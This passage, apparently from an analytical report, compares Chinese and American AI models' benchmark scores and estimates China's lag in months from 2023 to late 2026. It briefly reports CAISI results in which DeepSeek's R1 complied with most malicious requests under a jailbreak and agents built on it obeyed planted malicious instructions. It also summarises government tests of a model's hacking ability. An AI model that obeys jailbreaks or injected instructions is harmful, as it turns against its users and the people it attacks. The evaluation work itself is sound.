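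The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores from the end of 2025. Its last column gives the first American model with a higher score and how much earlier it came out.

| Chinese model | Release in 2025 | ECI | American model with a similar score | First better American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 29 April | 139.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | o1, 5 months earlier |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July | 145.3 | o4-mini (April 2025) | o3, 3 months earlier |
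| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 August | 138.5 | Grok 3 (February 2025) | o1, 9 months earlier |
| Kimi K2, updated version | 5 September | 140.4 | Grok 3 mini (February 2025) | o1, 9 months earlier |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 September | 145.3 | o4-mini (April 2025) | o3, 5 months earlier |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 145.1 | o4-mini (April 2025) | o3, 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December | 144.6 | o4-mini (April 2025) | o3, 8 months earlier |

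Qwen3 Thinking came closest to the American frontier, and then the best Chinese score stopped rising. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored about 145 points between July and December, but none clearly exceeded that. Over the same months the best American score rose from 147.4, for xAI's Grok 4, to 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lag grew mostly because months passed without a clearly higher Chinese score.

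China gained more in the number of strong developers than in the level of its best model. A plan that relies on an American lead can therefore no longer count on that lead growing when a single Chinese company has a setback. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored below R1 on the ECI, but this did not affect the national gap because Alibaba already had a better model.

Small differences in the table mean little. V3.1's score has an uncertainty range of 135.1 to 143.0. V3.1 also did better than the May version of R1 on several tests run by the US government, even though that version of R1 has a higher ECI score.

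### Where the seven months come from

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers January 2023 to the end of 2025. For each country, Epoch AI listed the models that had the country's highest ECI score at release. It dropped the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and China's Baichuan1-7B, because they were probably not the best models of their time. It then calculated the lag for each day and averaged the results, which ranged from 4 to 14 months.

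The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Epoch AI doesn't name the Chinese model in this comparison, but in a separate study of open-weight models it counts DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months.

Epoch AI doesn't name the pair of models behind the four-month minimum either, and two pairs fit. DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, and *How far behind are open models?* uses this pair as its example of a measured gap. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out four months after the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly outscored it.

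The lag in both pairs runs from the release of an American model that the Chinese one had matched. But Epoch AI's description of its method implies a later start, when a better American model appears. By that rule, R1 was only six weeks behind on the day it came out, because OpenAI had released o1 six weeks earlier. That is well below the published minimum, so Epoch AI probably counted from the matched model.

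China's average lag in 2025 depends on where the count starts. Calculated day by day from Epoch AI's scores, it was about six and a half months counting from the last American model that China had matched, and about four and a half months counting from the first American model that was clearly better. The first figure is close to the long-run average of seven months, so 2025 as a whole was a fairly ordinary year, despite R1.

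By the end of 2025, the lag was longer than average. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier, so the full length of that lag was still unknown.

Even this depends on which edition of the scores one uses. When Epoch AI refitted the index in 2026 with more test results, V3.2 rose to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. That put them less than a point apart, close enough to count as equal, so by the new scores DeepSeek matched o3 on 1 December, seven and a half months after o3's release.

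### Why open models seemed only three months behind

In October 2025, two months before the country comparison, Epoch AI published a much shorter estimate. It found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ability was 7 points.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but the two figures differ partly because American companies also release open models. In the summer of 2024 the best open model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight gap was zero for a while. The best Chinese models were still behind. *How far behind are open models?* also found that before July 2024 the gap was notably larger for Chinese open models than for open models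 in general, and that the two gaps have been almost the same since then.

Epoch AI's October study also used a looser test than the one-point rule. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, which allows a much bigger shortfall when scores are uncertain. For example, Qwen3 Thinking's uncertainty range of 141.9 to 148.4 includes the score of Grok 4, which xAI had released only 16 days earlier. Under the one-point rule, Qwen3 Thinking had matched only the Gemini model from March.

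Epoch AI also averaged the two lags differently, taking the open-weight lag over levels of ability and the country lag over days. A year-long gap adds many high daily values to the country average, so the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 has a large effect on the seven-month average.

### Eight points, but four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag since January at four months and the average gap in ability at 8 points. These don't seem to fit together. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take almost seven months to cross:

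12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's 5% rule, which can count an open model as having caught up with a closed one that is probably better. The four-month figure is the shortest lag that the data don't rule out. The stricter rule, based on central estimates, gives six months.

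The remaining month is probably an effect of treating the frontier as rising only when a new model comes out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. The American frontier went from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 came five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher than it. If the frontier had instead risen in a straight line between the two American models, it would have reached 151.6 in late September, making the lag nearly seven months.

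The looser rule could make the lag much shorter. If Kimi K2.6 won often enough to count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (which scored 154.2), the lag would be measured from February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released better models. It would then be about two and a half months.

Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of the gap between the two groups' abilities in early 2026, and four months is a cautious lower limit. The October figure of three months also rests on a loose rule, so the increase from three to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

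### What CAISI found in each field

CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's V3.1 and both versions of R1 in September 2025. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

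Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". CAISI's announcement did not give the lag in months. DeepSeek's models were nearly equal to the American ones on general knowledge.

In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI published these scores, in percent:

| Test | V3.1 | K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
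|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
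| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |

The release dates show the minimum lags. K2 Thinking did worse on both hacking tests and on software problems than Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier. Moonshot was therefore at least that far behind in those fields. In science and on one of the mathematics tests, K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 but not GPT-5, so it was at least three months behind. On the other mathematics test, it beat GPT-5 as well. CAISI included only a few American models, so the true lags could be longer.

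CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, especially in cybersecurity and mathematics. That is fair for Cybench, where the score didn't change, but the CVE-Bench score rose by 14 points in less than three months. A planner worried about cyberattacks should give that increase more weight than CAISI did in its summary.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the May version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on. These results fit Aschenbrenner's suspicion that Chinese developers would take fewer precautions and so move faster, although they don't show how much time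 DeepSeek saved.

### Research mathematics

K2 Thinking did well in competition mathematics but not on the hardest problems. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Epoch AI keeps almost all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The version used in 2025 had 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, according to Our World in Data.

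AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that the gap became more obvious as the problems got harder. V3.2 was the only open Chinese model to solve anything on Tier 4, with one of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five.

The seven months in the article's title match Epoch AI's general average. The Tier 4 result looks much worse for China, but it is hard to convert into a lag in months because scores near zero are on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. One more solution would have doubled DeepSeek's total.

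There are two reasons to be careful with FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could help its models. But Google has no such access, and its model did almost as well as OpenAI's. Epoch AI also found errors in 42% of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. When the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so the errors probably reduced the stronger models' measured advantage.

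### Do Chinese models do worse on fresh tasks?

Critics often say that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests. A model can learn questions that end up in its training data, or it can be trained so heavily on one kind of question that its score overstates its ability elsewhere. In both cases, it should do worse on tasks its developer has never seen.

*How far behind are open models?* is the broadest test of this idea. On nine public and eight private benchmarks, it measures how long open models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it, usually at each multiple of 5%. About 110 of these measurements produced the 2026 estimates of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew on both kinds of benchmark.

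Several things besides tuning could make the gap on private tests look longer. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some "private" tests are not fully private from American developers, as with OpenAI and FrontierMath. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, so part of the difference may come from the type of task. Each of these would exaggerate the apparent effect of tuning, so tuning probably accounts for less than the full four months.

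*Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had only caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks by the summer of 2025. None of them had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. On the ECI, however, Qwen3 Thinking scored about three points higher than o1.

METR's software tasks also suggest a longer lag. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for K2 Thinking, Moonshot's November model. That is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. On the ECI, K2 Thinking was level with o4-mini, which was less than seven months older. The difference is small but in the direction the critics would expect.

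V3's weaker showing on a new mathematics paper was an earlier hint of the same pattern. There is much less evidence from users. *DeepSeek v3.2 is okay and cheap but slow* concludes that V3.2 "underperforms its benchmarks" in practice, but its author asked for other people's experiences and got almost no replies.

CAISI's scores fit the charge less well. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are public, so Moonshot could have tuned K2 Thinking for them, but the model did poorly on both. Its best result against GPT-5 was on SMT 2025, one of the less widely used tests in the table. Chinese models seem to have been weak at long, multi-step tasks, whether or not the questions were secret. If so, tuning to public tests would explain only part of the difference between a model's benchmark scores and its usefulness at work.

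Epoch AI later measured the lag on tests it had assembled itself. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag for open models of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October). Both lags are shorter than the eight to ten months on private benchmarks but well above the headline figures of three and four months. An American developer that relied on those headline figures would probably have underestimated its lead over open Chinese models by several months, and so planned for less safety work than it had time to do.

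## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 in 2026

In 2026, published estimates of China's lag ranged from a couple of weeks to eleven months, sometimes for the same model. Analysts used different tests and compared Chinese models with different American ones. Some estimates were retrospective, while others were forecasts.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a short online exchange about Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, gives two estimates of the lag. The first was under two months. It compared K2.6, released in April, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which scored 54 and 53 respectively on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. (The exact dates, 5 February and 20 April, are two and a half months apart.) The second estimate was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6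 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave these scores, in percent:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
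| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | Not given | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All fields | CAISI's ability score (points) | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

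Two of the tests use material that isn't public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI also used a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference comes mostly from the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, three tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro was 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on these. Of the other six tests, it beat Opus 4.6 on four and was at most five points behind on the other two. The mathematics tests hardly affect the result, because all four models scored at least 90% on them.

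CAISI's estimate of roughly eight months is slightly longer than Epoch AI's average of seven for 2023 to 2025, but their methods are so different that a one-month difference is weak evidence of any change. CAISI fitted separate trend lines for the two countries using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It concludes only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by about that much, and doesn't claim that the gap was widening.

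The lag may not have been exactly eight months. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so hacking counted for a fifth of the total and a single set of puzzles for another fifth. Giving most of the weight to science and mathematics would have produced a much shorter lag. CAISI also used a simpler statistical model than the ECI does, with the same slope for every task. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those. It had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench, so outsiders couldn't check whether the test was fair.

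To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its eight-month figure is therefore a fair measurement of the abilities it chose to test, while DeepSeek's two-month figure depends on tests that DeepSeek selected.

The cost comparison is less useful. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Because the rule excludes the expensive models that DeepSeek considers V4 Pro's equals, the comparison doesn't show how much a customer of Opus 4.6 would save by switching. It also covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts.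 And it predates August, when DeepSeek raised its list prices for output between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Six answers for Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those models were 49, 7 and 37 days old, respectively.

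Some observers concluded that the lead had almost disappeared. In its headline, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

scaling01 objected that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On this view, the results showed that K3 was comparable to the American frontier in programming, but not in general. scaling01 then measured the lag in several ways:

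| Measure | Direction | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | Backward | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Backward | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | Backward | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | Backward | 6.1 |
| ECI, Moonshot's or Z.ai's own trend to Mythos Preview | Forward | 8.6–8.8 |
| ECI, trend of the best Chinese models to Mythos Preview | Forward | 11.0 |

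Changing the index adds at least three months. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand, and agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index in July. K3 did well on both. The ECI gives hard tests more influence, and the preliminary score for K3 included research mathematics, where it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI a better measure of general ability.

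Estimating the American lead from scaling01's trend lines adds about another month, because the lines smooth over sudden jumps and K3 was better than they predicted from earlier Chinese models.

The forward-looking estimates are longer because they use a stronger American model, Mythos Preview. It had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. K3 scored 155.5. On their trend lines, the best Chinese models as a group would reach 161 in March 2027, while Moonshot and Z.ai, projected separately, would reach it in late December 2026. The 90% interval for the group's lag ran from under nine months to over fourteen, even with Mythos Preview's score held fixed.

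K3's score was also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, the bottom of that interval is just below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the top is level with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The backward-looking lag could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months. scaling01 first estimated a score of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis result, and replaced that estimate only when test results from Epoch AI arrived. Without those results, the ECI would have seemed consistent with the shorter lags.

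Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI models, reached a similar estimate using METR's measurements of task length. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. On the ECI, the best open model was five points behind on 1 September, or a little over four months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. Four to six months is therefore the best-supported range for the backward-looking lag in the summer of 2026.

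The methods differ more on whether China was catching up. scaling01's curves showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, so the leader's progress on it may look slower than it is, and developers can train directly for the kinds of task it contains. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

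scaling01 suspected that even the ECI made the gap look too small. K3 seemed to be nearly twice as large as Opus 4.8, so it would need more computing power to run, and it also used more tokens to reason through a problem. A country with fewer chips could then run fewer copies of an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that heavier tuning of open models for benchmarks could also make the gap look too small.

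### Hacking

K3 was further behind in hacking than on general tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it before Moonshot released the weights. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot announced the model.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into an attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

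The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone gave it access to their network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets would usually be harder.

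UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into months, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models have safeguards against such requests, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal without special access, the practical difference between K3 and an American model was therefore smaller than these scores suggest.

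### Gaps in percent

In 2026 several organisations gave the gap as a percentage, which is less informative than a lag in months, though it sounds more precise. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The previous year's edition had compared Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on user votes. If the 2026 edition did the same, the gap is about 40 points on a score of around 1,500, and the better model would win about 56% of votes. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing how often either model wins.

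The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence published a series of figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The article mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, as part of the evidence, so the percentages probably compare LiveBench scores. China Daily's widely repeated October figure of 3% is Bloomberg Intelligence's next update, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

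Artificial Analysis (2026) found a much larger gap for the same model on an index with harder tests. In late October, it scored an updated V4.1 Flash at 32 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58, which put DeepSeek's model 45% behind. China Daily reported a gap of 3% that same month.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thought that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. His estimate for the earlier gap is much higher than the longest lag Epoch AI measured for China, which was 14 months. His estimate for the later gap is close to the lags on the Artificial Analysis index.

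### From K3 to December

Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model was K3 with further training. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points behind the leader.

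Four days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index. K3.1 Pro now scored 46, 12 points behind the leader and 11 behind GPT-6 Astra. Neither K3.1 Pro nor GPT-6 Astra had changed, but tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the new index, and K3.1 Pro did much worse on some of them. It had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming and other work in a command-line window. But on FrontierCode, whose programming tasks are private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

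The gap is hard to follow over time on an index that keeps changing. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), keeping the same tests for years doesn't solve this, because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a second index, the Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one continuous scale.

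*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Progress Index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and 52 days when it announced the model in October, at which point China already had it. By the same count, K3 was 84 days behind when Moonshot announced it, assuming Moonshot released its weights on 27 July as planned.

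In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag between open and closed models on an earlier Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would disappear on 3 December 2026. Dborin rightly doubted the result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

Raschka's comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched it in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If independent tests confirm this, the Chinese lag in December was shorter than 93 days. But K3's lag had been two or three months longer on the ECI than on the Progress Index, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro. A backward-looking lag of three to five months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026.

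### The American acceleration

The best American models improved unusually fast in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set a record of 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index later that month, according to Hong (2026), in an Epoch AI article on how well the two models do practical work. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in one edition of the index and about 162 in another, so the best score rose by roughly 12 to 15 points in six and a half months, compared with less than eight at the old pace of 14 points a year.

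This acceleration lengthened the forward-looking gap. K3 scored 155.5 points in July, and scaling01 estimated that Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would reach 174 in roughly November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro was probably ahead of that schedule. If it would score about 162 on the ECI, Moonshot would gain the remaining 12 points by September 2027, ten months after Fable 5.2. An American planner in December 2026 could thus describe the lead as three months or as most of a year, but only the longer figure is an estimate of how long China would need to catch up with Fable 5.2.

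That forecast is too long if Chinese developers soon learn the new American methods, but it could also be too short. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing might delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. In the same week, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

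### What American developers had not released

All these counts leave out models that only their developers can use. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had finished training Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had finished GPT-6, and argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if the two companies had released them immediately. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, less than seven weeks after K3, and GPT-6 Astra was available by October. The timing of American releases therefore accounted for at least part of the apparent catch-up in July.

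The evidence from November is thinner. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept a Mythos version, without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. The Mythos version may be much more useful for hacking, but it is a twin of Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was holding back greater general ability. A few days before the release, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008 in three days, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). The unreleased model could have been Fable 5.2 itself.

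Mythos Preview is the only model held back by Anthropic for which outsiders can estimate how long China took to match it. scaling01 rated it about as capable as Fable 5, with scores of 161 for Mythos Preview and 160 for Fable 5, and K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If that ranking is right, a Chinese developer had reached Mythos Preview's general level by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic launched the model and almost eight months after Anthropic employees first used it.

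The forecasts in July had been longer, about nine to eleven months from the launch. The Progress Index seems to favour Chinese models more than the ECI does, and it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview at hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. But a developer that had stopped at Mythos Preview in April, counting on an eleven-month lead, might have lost its general lead more than four months early.

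## How forecasters and officials changed their estimates

In 2023 and 2024, some well-known Americans believed that China was two or three years behind in AI. By mid-2025, most public estimates were between three and six months. The measured lag had shrunk much less, since the longest lag Epoch AI found from 2023 onwards was 14 months. Most of the revision therefore corrected earlier overestimates, and only part of it reflected faster Chinese progress, while several people revised their estimates too far.

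### Shorter estimates

Eric Schmidt revised his estimate the most, and did so before DeepSeek released V3. In 2021 he told a Senate committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. In October 2023 he still thought China was "a couple years behind", though the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported that he expected it to win in the end.

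CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* quotes Schmidt telling Bloomberg in May 2024 that the American lead was probably two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity". That would match or exceed the two years in Aschenbrenner's good case. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports that Schmidt also warned against regulating too early, because rules could make the United States less competitive.

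Eric Schmidt changed his mind in autumn 2024. In an interview about his new book, he said a meeting had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind, and added "I'm now wrong". CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him naming Alibaba's Qwen and a second new model, probably Tencent's Hunyuan. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he told a Harvard audience on 18 November that the United States was falling behind. He argued that China had found enough chips despite the export controls, and that it had more electricity and larger subsidies. In a television interview in mid-December, he also named DeepSeek.

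Schmidt first overestimated the American lead and then underestimated it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month that he estimated a lead of two or three years, and DeepSeek-V3 overtook it seven and a half months later. But no Chinese model led the public frontier in November 2024 or at any time in the following year.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China and the founder of 01.AI, which made the Yi models that Aschenbrenner had cited, made a much better estimate before DeepSeek became famous. In September 2024 he said the best Chinese language models were six to nine months behind American ones and weaker ones about 15 months behind, NBC DFW reported. Epoch AI later put the average gap at seven months.

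R1 then led Lee to cut his estimate. In March 2025 he said China was "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some areas, including the software that runs large computing systems (The Edge Malaysia, 2025). His reason was that companies such as DeepSeek had worked out how to use chips and algorithms more efficiently (The Kathmandu Post, 2025).

By November 2026 Lee's estimate of the American lead was longer than his first. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he put Chinese open-weight models six to 12 months behind the biggest American developers. He also thought the United States was "way ahead" at making breakthroughs.

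Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at first focused more on DeepSeek's originality than on how many months China was behind. In February 2025 he called its model "probably the best work" from China but saw no new scientific advance in it, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. The next day he said DeepSeek had apparently reported only the cost of its final training round and was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". He also claimed that Google's Gemini was more efficient (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

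Hassabis had a shorter estimate by January 2026, when he said Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind", closer than he would have expected a year or two earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). Four days later he put the gap at six months. Both statements are consistent with what he said in 2025, because a country can copy quickly without inventing much.

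Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded a smaller lead without giving a number. Shortly after R1 came out, he wrote about his own company's lead, saying that OpenAI would still produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how close China was, and he answered that the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025).

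### The same number with a new argument

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, estimated the American lead at three to six months in both January and June 2025. He based the January estimate on R1, which he called comparable to o1, a model he said had come out about four months earlier. The model released four months earlier was actually o1-preview, o1's weaker predecessor, but the estimate was still reasonable because R1 was only slightly better than o1-preview. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* also reports his view that America could keep its lead by building data centres and having the most advanced chips.

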